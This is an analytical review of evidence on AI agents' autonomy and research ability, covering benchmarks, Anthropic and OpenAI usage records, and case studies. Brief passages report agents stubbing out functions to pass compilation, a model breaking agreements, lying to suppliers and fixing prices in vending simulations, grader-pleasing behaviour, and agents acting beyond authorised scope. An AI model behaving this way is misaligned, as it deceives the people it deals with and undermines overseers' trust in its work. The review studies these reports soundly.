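Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), tested agents on whole projects. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result, so the failure probably wasn't specific to one model.

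The two cases show that agents can do the engineering for a research project by themselves. The rejections are weaker evidence of how often agents fail. If the authors would accept half of all such projects, two rejections would happen a quarter of the time. Even at an acceptance rate of 77%, this would happen about 5% of the time. The two cases therefore rule out only the view that agents almost always succeed at this kind of work.

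The verdicts also depend on the judges. A paper's authors know best which approaches to their question fail, but they may also prefer the answer they reached. Judgments of research vary a lot even among people without that preference. In 2021, two NeurIPS committees independently reviewed the same 882 papers and disagreed about 23% of them. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Kirgis and colleagues' results are most useful for showing where the difficulty lies, since the agents could do the engineering but experts still didn't accept the research.

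### Professional work, judged by people

The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released in October 2025, covers a much wider range of work. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed in fields such as architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare each agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. At launch, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

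That score is more than a year old, so it is weak evidence about present agents. It also measured more than judgment. Many of the rejected projects had corrupted or empty files, missing parts, or drawings of the same object that didn't match each other. A careful agent that could open the files and look at its own work could catch most of these faults without any taste in design. Agents could therefore score much higher on this index even if their judgment stayed the same.

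A METR study, described in The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, allows a cleaner comparison because automatic tests and people scored the same work. Four developers who maintain open-source software projects reviewed 296 code contributions that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. The developers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have rejected about half of the AI contributions that passed the automatic tests.

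The maintainers also reviewed the original human solutions, which the projects had already adopted, and approved only 68% of them. METR treated 68% as the highest rate anyone could expect and scaled the models' scores accordingly, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. The models' adjusted approval rate was still about 24 percentage points below their score on the automatic tests. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's 50% time horizon was about 50 minutes with automatic scoring and about 8 minutes with the maintainers' scoring.

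The choice of scorer therefore shortened this model's horizon by a factor of about six, although its code was the same in both cases. Not all of the difference was about judgment. METR found that "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections came from basic functional errors that the tests had missed, and better tests could catch those automatically. The agents also could not revise their code after a reviewer's comments, as a human contributor normally would. The shorter horizon is still more relevant for an agent working without supervision, because it would have no reviewer to comment on its code.

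The newest models in the study date from 2025. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the main problem had already shifted from code that failed to code that worked but was poorly written.

### Which properties make a task hard for agents?

If agents do well mainly where they can check their own progress, the pattern might already be visible in METR's older suite of tasks. One researcher looked for it by having GPT-5.4 explore the test environment for each task and answer about 25 questions, nearly all yes-or-no. The questions included whether an agent could see its exact score whenever it wanted, whether it could improve that score in small steps, whether known methods would be enough, and whether the task resembled the ones developers train on.

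The researcher then compared the answers with the results of four leading models from late 2025 and early 2026. Longer tasks are harder anyway, so the researcher used the difference between the models' success rate and the rate that METR's curve predicts for a task of that length. If the curve predicts 60% and the models manage 35%, for example, the task is 25 percentage points harder than its length suggests.

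The three properties that the researcher had named in advance as the most promising had small effects, one of them in the wrong direction. Only one of the others, whether an agent could succeed by combining approaches it already knew, reached statistical significance, and it did so barely and on just one of three measures. The researcher had set a stricter threshold than usual because, with 25 unrelated properties and the ordinary 5% threshold, there is a 72% chance that at least one will look significant by luck.

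This is weak evidence against the idea that checkability matters, because every task in the suite is a software task with an automatic score. Agents may do far worse on tasks without such a score, but the suite includes none. The properties also tend to occur together. METR noticed that agents do better on MirrorCode, another set of programming tasks, than on its own suite. It suggested that the reason might be MirrorCode's precise specifications, AI companies already training on similar tasks, or both. To tell which matters, researchers would need tasks that have one property without the other.

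The data were also noisy. Runs in which a model cheated counted as failures, and yes-or-no answers describe any task only crudely. The researcher still believes that agents are much better at some kinds of software task than others. Their best guess is that agents do better when a task is close to the training data and when they can improve their score step by step.

### Does skill on checkable tasks carry over to judgment?

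Training on checkable rewards may never produce good judgment, or it may just take longer. Much of the gap may also come from how people score judgment.

The best evidence for a lasting limit is that the gains have stayed close to what developers trained for. Epoch AI found acceleration on three of its four measures, and those three mostly cover programming and mathematics. The fourth, WeirdML V2, tests whether models can solve unusual machine-learning problems without external tools. It is also scored automatically, but developers haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on this setup, and progress on it didn't accelerate in the same way. If skill doesn't carry over to a neighbouring kind of programming, it seems less likely to carry over to choosing research directions. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily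 have missed a change.

The commentator Zvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports a similar imbalance in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. He writes that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. One would expect this from a model trained on grades that only partly reflect quality. But this is one person's impression of one model, and he had thought the problem was in the past. If earlier models handled it better, the problem looks more like a fault in Astra's training than a limit on the method.

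Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real research work is growing, because between June and October the tasks that OpenAI's agents complete reliably inside the company lengthened much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. A growing gap doesn't imply a ceiling on real work. If the length of tasks that agents complete reliably doubled every 3.6 months on benchmarks and every 6 months on real work, the ratio between the two lengths would double every 9 months, but the length on real work would still quadruple every year.

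The evidence that judgment is improving late is stronger than the evidence that it has stopped improving. METR's ratings of AI-designed evaluations rose within a year. OpenAI estimates that agents' success rate on its own four-to-eight-hour research tasks rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. Those tasks mix judgment with routine work, and the results don't clearly separate the two. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models, even though the coding work sounds easier to check.

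Developers can also turn some judgments into tasks with checkable answers. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues did this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). They took pairs of competing ideas from published papers, hid the results and asked which idea had performed better. They trained GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 pairs and let it search earlier papers. On ideas about language processing, it picked the better idea 64.4% of the time, while human experts did so 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. Leading models without this training also did no better than chance on the full test.

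This result weakens the argument that quick rewards can teach only narrow technical skills, since experienced researchers value the ability to guess which idea will work. But that ability is only part of research judgment. Someone had already thought of both ideas in each pair and considered them worth testing, and a model that can pick the better one may be unable to come up with either.

Scoring explains some of the gap but probably not all of it. People are inconsistent judges, as the NeurIPS committees and the software maintainers both showed, so they may reject a model's work that is as good as much of what they accept. But METR adjusted for this in the maintainer study and still found a difference of 24 points. Much of that difference arose because the automatic tests were too lenient, so scores on checkable tasks overstated the models' ability to write usable code. A fair comparison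 between checkable work and judgment would therefore show a smaller gap, mainly because the models would score lower on the checkable work.

A delay is therefore the most plausible explanation where someone can turn a judgment into a prediction with a known answer, or where an expert can review the work soon after the agent finishes. The case for a longer-lasting limit is stronger for decisions that take years to evaluate. People learn to make such decisions from a few examples with slow results, which shows that it is possible, but present training methods need far more examples than a person does. More compute would not make the results arrive sooner. A company that started a thousand research programmes at once would learn from a thousand results instead of one, but it would still have to wait years to find out which programmes had been good ideas.

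## Usage records from companies that deploy agents

Companies' usage records reflect the behavior of both agents and their users, and the two are hard to separate. Users choose which tasks to hand over and can step in whenever they like, whereas in a controlled test researchers choose the task and nobody interrupts the agent.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from its public API, through which customers' own software sends requests to Claude. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from beginning to end. It also sampled nearly a million tool calls from the API, each a single action such as running a command or sending a message. The API covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but Anthropic can't join the calls into sessions, so only the Claude Code records show how long an agent works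 alone.

Anthropic measured how long Claude works in a single turn, which starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, as the number of users doubled and people returned from their holidays to more tightly defined work.

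Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action before it happens and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong.

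That is plausible, but longer turns could produce the same numbers. If a turn lasts twice as long and the chance of an interruption in each minute stays the same, the interruption rate rises from 5% to almost 10%. The heaviest users are also unusual. The approval data cover only accounts opened after 19 September, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day or more. Some of them may have used the agent heavily because they trusted it from the start.

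Claude also limited its own independence by stopping to ask for clarification. On complex tasks, it did this more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops, Claude offered the user a choice between approaches. In another 23%, it needed a password or other access, or asked for approval before acting. A more capable model under the same rules would still have to make many of those stops. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, which partly explains how often it stops.

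### Could agents already do more than people allow?

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. The length of the longest turns rose smoothly, and Anthropic argues that it would have jumped with each release if better models had caused the growth. But Anthropic also names improvements to Claude Code as a likely cause. Those improvements make the agent more capable, so any growth they caused isn't evidence of unused ability.

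The comparison with benchmarks is even weaker. Anthropic compares METR's 50% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, with the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code, which lasted about 42 minutes. It warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, because a time horizon measures human working time. If Claude works ten times as fast as a programmer, a 42-minute turn contains work that would take the programmer seven hours, which is longer than METR's figure.

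Turn length is a poor proxy for autonomy for other reasons too. A faster model has shorter turns without being less independent, and an agent stuck in a loop has longer ones. Most turns are probably short because most requests are small. If an agent fixes a typo and stops after 45 seconds, the short turn doesn't show that the user was unwilling to give it more autonomy.

Usage records from Anthropic's own staff provide better evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff were able to intervene less without getting worse results. However, Anthropic released better models during that period, so staff might not have been able to do this in August.

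Claude also judged which tasks were hard and whether they had succeeded, so this result depends on a model grading its own work. Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from checking the underlying data by hand. The turn lengths don't depend on Claude's judgment, since they come from timing records. On the API, Claude judged that a human was involved in some way in 73% of tool calls. Anthropic's checks found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, which would make the true share lower. But customers may also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't observe it.

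An overhang probably exists. Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, and ExxonMobil deliberately gives its agents less latitude than their capability ratings would allow. But the records are much better evidence that agents have little latitude than that they have unused capability, and they don't show how large the overhang is. They also contain few of the cases where latitude matters most. Only 0.8% of the API actions appeared to be irreversible, and nearly half of all tool calls were for software engineering, where people can usually test a change before they rely on it.

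### Who directs the work

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who decided what to do, which turn lengths don't show. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read the transcripts, listed the meaningful decisions in each session, and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. It separated planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, from execution decisions, such as which files to change. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

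Claude's 30% share of planning may overstate how often it chose goals, because planning in this study includes picking an approach, which is usually a choice of means. The method also gives deciding to build a payment system the same weight as deciding which of two features to build first. On the other hand, the study may understate agents' autonomy because it leaves out non-interactive sessions, in which no person exchanges messages with the agent as it works. Anthropic says these make up a substantial share of activity, and agents may well have the most latitude in them.

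Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject, taking about twelve actions after a prompt from an expert and about five after one from a novice. Anthropic calls a session a verified success if there is hard evidence for it, such as passing tests. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users at the intermediate level and above. These success rates come from comparing sessions with the same kind of work and similar estimated value.

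How far an agent gets alone therefore seems to depend partly on who instructs it. An accountant who lists the exact rules a script must enforce, for example, leaves the agent less to guess. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the expertise rating and the judgment of success come from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way around, so a user may look less expert because a session went badly.

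### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's records are closer to a capability test because they give success rates for tasks of different lengths. In September, OpenAI described using an AI classifier to judge whether an agent had succeeded at a researcher's request, and grouping the requests by how long a person would have needed. It excluded cases in which the outcome was uncertain. The November update uses a revised method and reports how often agents succeeded without human intervention:

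| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied widely with the kind of work. OpenAI reports 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code to run finished models. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also lists 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and tests models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives results for broader categories, with agents succeeding at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure.

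Some of these differences may have little to do with skill. An agent that watches a training run has an easy job whenever nothing goes wrong. If monitoring requests also tend to be shorter than coding requests, part of the gap is due to length.

The rise since March is also hard to interpret, because researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's own warning about this. If agents always completed 80% of routine tasks and 20% of difficult ones, their overall success rate would still rise from 23% to 46% as routine tasks grew from 5% to 43% of the tasks researchers gave them.

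A shift that large within one length band is unlikely, but a smaller one may well have happened. Between January and August, OpenAI saw notable growth in the use of agents for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two kinds of work with the highest published success rates. It also saw researchers hand over longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower the success rate and hide some of the improvement. Together, these changes could have raised or lowered the overall success rate.

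The measure is strict because it counts only successes without intervention. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data involved at least one intervention. If half still did in October, an unaided success rate of 35% would correspond to an overall success rate of 70%. The measure can also exclude tasks that the agent would have finished alone, such as when a researcher steps in to suggest a quicker method.

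By October, agents at OpenAI were running for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, up from half a day in May. Researchers can't be watching most of this work closely, since even one who did nothing else for eight hours would have only about ten and a half minutes for each hour of it. This is good evidence that agents have been given more latitude, but weaker evidence of their capability, because many of those hours may go into attempts that fail.

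### What researchers still do themselves

People at OpenAI still choose the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI reports that high-level planning accounts for a minimal share of the text that agents produce. That share alone is a poor measure of how much agents influence research direction, because choosing a direction can take one sentence even when carrying it out takes a million lines of code and logs.

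OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that the pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with the coding agent Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

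These are recollections, and an idea that emerges in conversation may have no single author. But the researchers had little reason to exaggerate Codex's role, so their accounts are decent evidence that an agent can contribute to a research idea while a person directs the conversation. The accounts aren't evidence that Codex could have found the problem alone. Researchers still consider themselves better than agents at choosing research directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Some complained that agents lack research taste and produce sloppy work that people must check closely before scaling it up. One pretraining researcher thought he was better than agents at telling which ideas deserved attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

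The same researchers value the agents highly. In an informal poll, 27 of 28 preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. In a larger survey, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's staff to keep frontier coding agents for three months. People can value a tool this much even if they have to supervise it constantly, so the answers are better evidence of usefulness than of autonomy.

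Anthropic publishes a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", which it put at 26% in August 2026. According to Infobae, Claude leads a task if it can complete most of the work from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. None of the work Anthropic measured ran entirely without people.

The 26% can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 46%, because Anthropic's figure is a share of all its research work and OpenAI's is a share of the tasks that researchers gave to agents. If researchers gave agents half of their work and agents finished 46% of that half, agents would have finished 23% of the total. "Most of a task" is also a generous standard when the remaining part is the hardest. And AI can greatly speed up a company's research while mainly assisting people, as Anthropic's staff told METR.

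### Minutes at work, hours on benchmarks

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses company records to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do at work. He puts the 80% time horizon at about 16 minutes on OpenAI's tasks and about 9 minutes on Google's. The Google figure comes from a chart that Google DeepMind published when it released its Gemini Argon model. The chart resembles OpenAI's but covers only one period, so it shows no trend. Naam calculates that benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure.

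Multiplying back gives benchmark horizons of 8.8 hours and 6.2 hours. Naam extrapolates these from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that five more points double the 80% horizon. The last measured value he cites is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which would lower the ratios to 15 and 27. Kinniment and colleagues' newer tests suggest a similar value, since a 50% horizon of 40 hours with a slope of 0.6 also implies an 80% horizon of 4 hours. The gap is large on either calculation, but the ratio of 33 depends on an estimate that could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

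Naam raised his figure to 16 minutes to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He seems not to have made the same adjustment for Google. METR's curve allows a rough check. If the tasks in OpenAI's two bands are assumed to take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the middle of each band on a logarithmic scale, the October results give a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

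The match is partly luck, because this calculation includes no adjustment and Naam's does. The shorter band begins at two hours, far above the 80% point, so that point depends largely on the assumed shape of the curve. Still, 16 minutes is a reasonable estimate from OpenAI's data if a good enough agent could complete every request.

### Ambiguous requests and faster experts

Many real requests to agents have faults. A researcher may describe a task badly, ask for something impossible or send the agent to a broken tool. METR tries to remove such faults from its tests, but in a company they limit the success rate. If a fifth of the requests can't be fulfilled, the agent can succeed on at most 80% of them.

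A modest share of hopeless requests changes the result considerably. The table applies the same rough calculation to OpenAI's March and October figures, assuming that the share was the same in both months:

| Requests no agent could complete | 80% horizon on the rest, March | 80% horizon on the rest, October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months |
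| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months |
| 30% | 25 minutes | 77 minutes | 4 months |

This matters most for Naam's claim that the gap is widening, which rests on the slow growth of OpenAI's 80% horizon since June. If a fixed share of requests were hopeless, they would hold the success rate down, and the 80% horizon would grow slowly even as the agents improved. The 50% horizon is less sensitive to such requests. Calculated the same way, without adjusting for them, it rose from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling about every five months. That is slower than the 3.6-month doubling time on METR's newest tasks, but not dramatically so.

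These doubling times are rough because each month has only two points, and the true share of hopeless requests is unknown. But 80% may be a high standard even for people, since the open-source maintainers in METR's study approved only 68% of the human solutions. OpenAI's records don't include human colleagues attempting the same requests without asking a question, so it is unknown how far the agents fall below a person.

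Human times are also hard to compare, because someone who knows the project can be up to ten times faster than METR's testers. An 8.8-hour benchmark task might therefore take an expert 53 minutes. That is still more than three times Naam's 16 minutes, so he is right that the difference in speed can't close the gap by itself. But if 20% of OpenAI's requests were also hopeless, the October horizon would be 44 minutes, and the gap would almost disappear.

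That combination favours the benchmarks. Tenfold is the top of the range, and the correction applies only if OpenAI's time estimates are for an expert who already knows the code. If they are for a capable newcomer, as METR's are, no correction is needed. The gap is probably real, because agents also did worse in METR's own studies when people judged their work, but it could be anything from slight to more than thirtyfold.

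### Tasks that never enter the records

People's choices about what to delegate affect the success rate as well as the trend. Researchers have little reason to give an agent work they expect it to botch, so success on delegated tasks probably overstates how well agents would do on all research work. The opposite can happen with short tasks, because someone who can fix an ordinary fault in five minutes may not bother to write a prompt and may use the agent only when the fault looks strange. That would lower the success rate on short tasks, which heavily affects the 80% horizon.

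A recorded success is still useful evidence. If an agent finished a six-hour task without intervention, and the classifier was right that it succeeded, the agent could do that task in a real company with untidy code and imperfect instructions. No benchmark provides such evidence. Failures are harder to use, because a transcript may not show whether the agent lacked the ability, the request was impossible or the researcher gave up early. An agent that nobody trusts with a month-long project will also have no month-long successes on record, even if it could complete such a project.

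OpenAI has published success rates only for tasks of up to eight hours. In September, it announced an automated "research intern" that it said could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It gave no success rate for the system. Extending the October curve beyond its data to a three-day task (24 working hours) gives a success rate of about 17% without intervention. Human direction could raise that rate considerably, so OpenAI's claim may well be true even if the agent would usually fail the same tasks alone.

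## Case reports of long runs and of agents that choose their own goals

A case report can show that an agent has done a particular job at least once, but it gives no success rate, because few people write up failed attempts. If 20 teams each try something with a 5% chance of working, there is a 64% chance that at least one will succeed. The people who write these reports usually took part in the work, and they may leave out help they gave. So for each case it matters who set the goal, who could intervene and how often they did, how success was judged, and what failed.

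### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a popular program for running and building JavaScript software. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a programming language in which programmers manage memory themselves, and it kept crashing and leaking memory. In May 2026 he had agents translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory-management mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the job took 11 days.

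Sumner set the goal and much of the method. He wanted a mechanical translation that kept Bun's structure and behaviour. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and tried the procedure on three files before starting on all 1,448. He then ran about 50 workflows, which are scripted loops that hand out work to agents, with up to 64 working at once. In a typical loop, one agent wrote code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied the corrections.

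He could intervene at any time but doesn't say how often he did. He spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output, and when something went wrong he usually had Claude change the loop instead of fixing the code by hand. About two minutes into the full translation, agents that shared the same files began to disrupt one another's work, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, the agents replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

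Bun suited this treatment because it already had a thorough test suite. The tests were written in TypeScript, not Zig, so they also worked on the Rust version. On Linux they made about 1.4 million checks. Nobody had to decide what the new program should do, because it was meant to do the same things as the old one. The agents could also make many mistakes and still finish, because the compiler and the tests exposed most of them quickly. At one point the code had about 16,000 compiler errors.

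Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all six platforms and he had checked that the tests were running. Even so, 19 known faults got through, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, for example, an assertion (a line that checks whether something is true) runs in every version of the program, but the Rust equivalent that the agents used is left out of the released version. One of these lines also did necessary work, so the released version skipped that work while the developers' version ran correctly.

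The model use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that the same work would have taken three engineers who knew the code a year. If each engineer works 2,000 hours a year, the agents did the equivalent of 6,000 hours of engineering work at $27.50 an hour, not counting Sumner's own time.

Most of the port consisted of separate files, errors and failing tests, which METR wouldn't count as one long task, so it doesn't give the agents a 6,000-hour time horizon. Some of the work required a view of the whole program, such as splitting the code into about 100 parts without circular dependencies. The port shows that agents can finish a very large checkable job under close supervision. The early mistakes suggest that they couldn't have done it without Sumner, though this is unknown. He also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and used a Claude model before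 its release, advantages that few others had.

### Who steered the mathematics?

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had made progress on the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros describe how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros relevant to the primes lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do, and Claude raised that lower bound to 67.2%.

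Sumner, who isn't a mathematician, chose the problem here too. He asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself and left the mathematics to the model. Claude failed at that but found the new bound along the way, so the agent partly chose what to work toward, within a goal that a person had set. Anthropic describes Sumner's input as mostly encouragement, such as "keep going".

A longer account, Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, suggests more human steering than that. Claude wrote it from the logs of the work, and no person edited it. In the 54-hour session, one instance of Claude acted as coordinator and wrote instructions for about 60 others. The human offered three starting ideas and told the coordinator to pursue all six steps of a plan at once, including steps the coordinator had called a moonshot. After Claude proved that at least half of the zeros lie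 on the line, the human told it to aim for two thirds.

The human's most useful intervention may have been asking for new ideas after almost everything had failed. One agent had already found an obstacle that later became the starting point for the proof, but the coordinator did nothing with it for twelve hours, until the human made that request. None of the human's messages seems to have contained a step of the argument. They set a target and kept the agents working towards it, which an agent working alone would have had to do for itself.

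The account is unusually open about failure. It sorts the 60 launches by what each turned out to be for:

| Purpose | Agents launched |
|---|---|
| Attempts on the hypothesis that failed or went unused | 30 |
| Checking claims and proofs | 13 |
| Other results | 7 |
| Work that helped the paper but not its main proof | 6 |
| Core ideas of the proof | 2 |
| Reviewing the literature | 1 |
| Writing the paper | 1 |

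An earlier session had used about a thousand short-lived agents and produced 106 candidate ideas, none of which contributed to the proof. A reader who saw only the finished paper would badly overestimate how often such attempts succeed. Failed attempts are tolerable in mathematics because a correct proof can be recognised when it appears. Agents told to find errors challenged each claim, and two Anthropic mathematicians and two outside experts examined the paper. Another Anthropic employee and Claude also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

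On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis, which made the August bound obsolete. He said he had found the proof with Claude. He built on a 1969 proof of a similar statement and credits Claude with the crucial steps, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. The organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library certified the proof a day later, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. By early December, no human fully understood the proof, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard observed in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

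That result makes it hard to argue that agents can only do routine work. But an expert worked with Claude for months and directed the project towards a promising approach, so the result is weaker evidence about what Claude can do unaided. People also picked the problems in the other cases. When Alpöge and Claude disproved another old conjecture in July, Alpöge thanked a colleague for suggesting the problem, according to Smithsonian's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

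### Agents that run shops

Running a shop requires sensible small decisions every day for months, and no final proof or test suite shows that the work is done. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's offices and gave it the goal of making a profit. People restocked the shelves, and customers could message the agent at any time.

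Customers' messages often made the agent's job harder. Customers talked it into discounts, and it also bought metal cubes that it sold at a loss. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the agent could handle suppliers, prices and stock, but that its mistakes and the discounts added up and the first phase made no profit. The second phase went better, but it introduced a newer model, new instructions, more tools and extra roles all at once, so nobody can tell which of them helped.

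Andon Labs also built a simulation, Vending-Bench, in which nobody intervenes. In the second version, as Epoch AI describes it, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year, some suppliers try to cheat it, and the published score is the average of five runs. The agent starts with $500 and exchanges 3,000 to 6,000 messages over the year, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. That is only 8 to 16 messages per simulated day, far less activity than running a real shop involves. The test is also more forgiving than the r^H model, because a bad day costs some money but leaves the business running.

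In a competition reported in July and August 2026, three models ran competing vending machines in a simulation and could email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) adds that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers.

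The typical failure has therefore changed. The office shopkeeper failed to make money, whereas Opus 5 made money in ways that could lead to legal action against a real owner. This counts as success if only the bank balance is scored. But dishonesty didn't guarantee profit. In one test listed by Distill Intelligence, which collects news about Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5 fixed prices in most runs and still underperformed.

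Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real shops. One agent, Mona, has made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales and lost money on an event it accepted for publicity. Sales aren't profit, so the figure is weak evidence of whether Mona can run a business.

### What agents do without a task

In all these cases, a person set the agent's goal. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave agents no task, to see what they would do with some choice of goal. He ran six leading models of 2025 three times each, with a prompt that included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want." The agents could store notes and send messages to a human operator, who replied but did not otherwise intervene. They could not run code. After each response, the software restarted the agent with that response as input, and each run ended after ten cycles.

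Seven of the 18 agents gave themselves projects, seven wrote philosophy about their own nature, and four ran experiments on themselves. One agent based on OpenAI's o3 started from ant colonies and invented a search algorithm that uses repellent scent trails. It wrote a program to test the idea but couldn't run it, so it found four bugs by reasoning through the code. A Gemini agent predicted its own first action in the next cycle, got it wrong, and designed a better experiment. Szeider only sorted the runs by type and had no standard for judging their success.

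All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, while all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Every model had the same prompt, so training is the most likely cause of the difference. Szeider also thinks the patterns come from training data, not from self-awareness.

Agreement between runs of one model is not very surprising, because Szeider set the randomness of most models' output close to zero, which tends to make a model respond to the same prompt in much the same way. Grok 4 still did something different in each of its three runs, so small differences during a run can change what an agent pursues.

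The agents' similarities may owe more to the prompt, which described an autonomous being that exists in cycles, has memories and must choose what to explore. This resembles the opening of a story about a machine waking up, and 11 of the 18 agents made themselves their subject. The agents also had little else to investigate, since they had a notebook but no way to run code. The operator had some influence too. When one Claude agent asked how their "game" could be won, the operator mentioned being mortal, and the agent began to write about how finitude creates meaning.

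An ordinary preference should survive a change of wording and persist when acting on it means giving something up, but Szeider tested neither. Asking the models about their inner lives wouldn't settle whether they have preferences, because their ratings disagree. When he had them rate how much experience lay behind the same transcripts, scores ranged from 1 to 9 on a ten-point scale depending on which model did the rating. The results look most like habits from training that a suggestive prompt brought out. Such habits still matter in practice because they can shape what an agent does when its instructions are vague.

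None of Szeider's agents asked for more powers or tried to continue past the end of its session, but they had almost no means of doing so. In 2026, some agents with far better tools acted outside the scope their developers had authorised during tests, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, suggests that such incidents may now be normal. They are evidence that an agent can persist beyond what it is permitted to do, but not that it has chosen a goal of its own.

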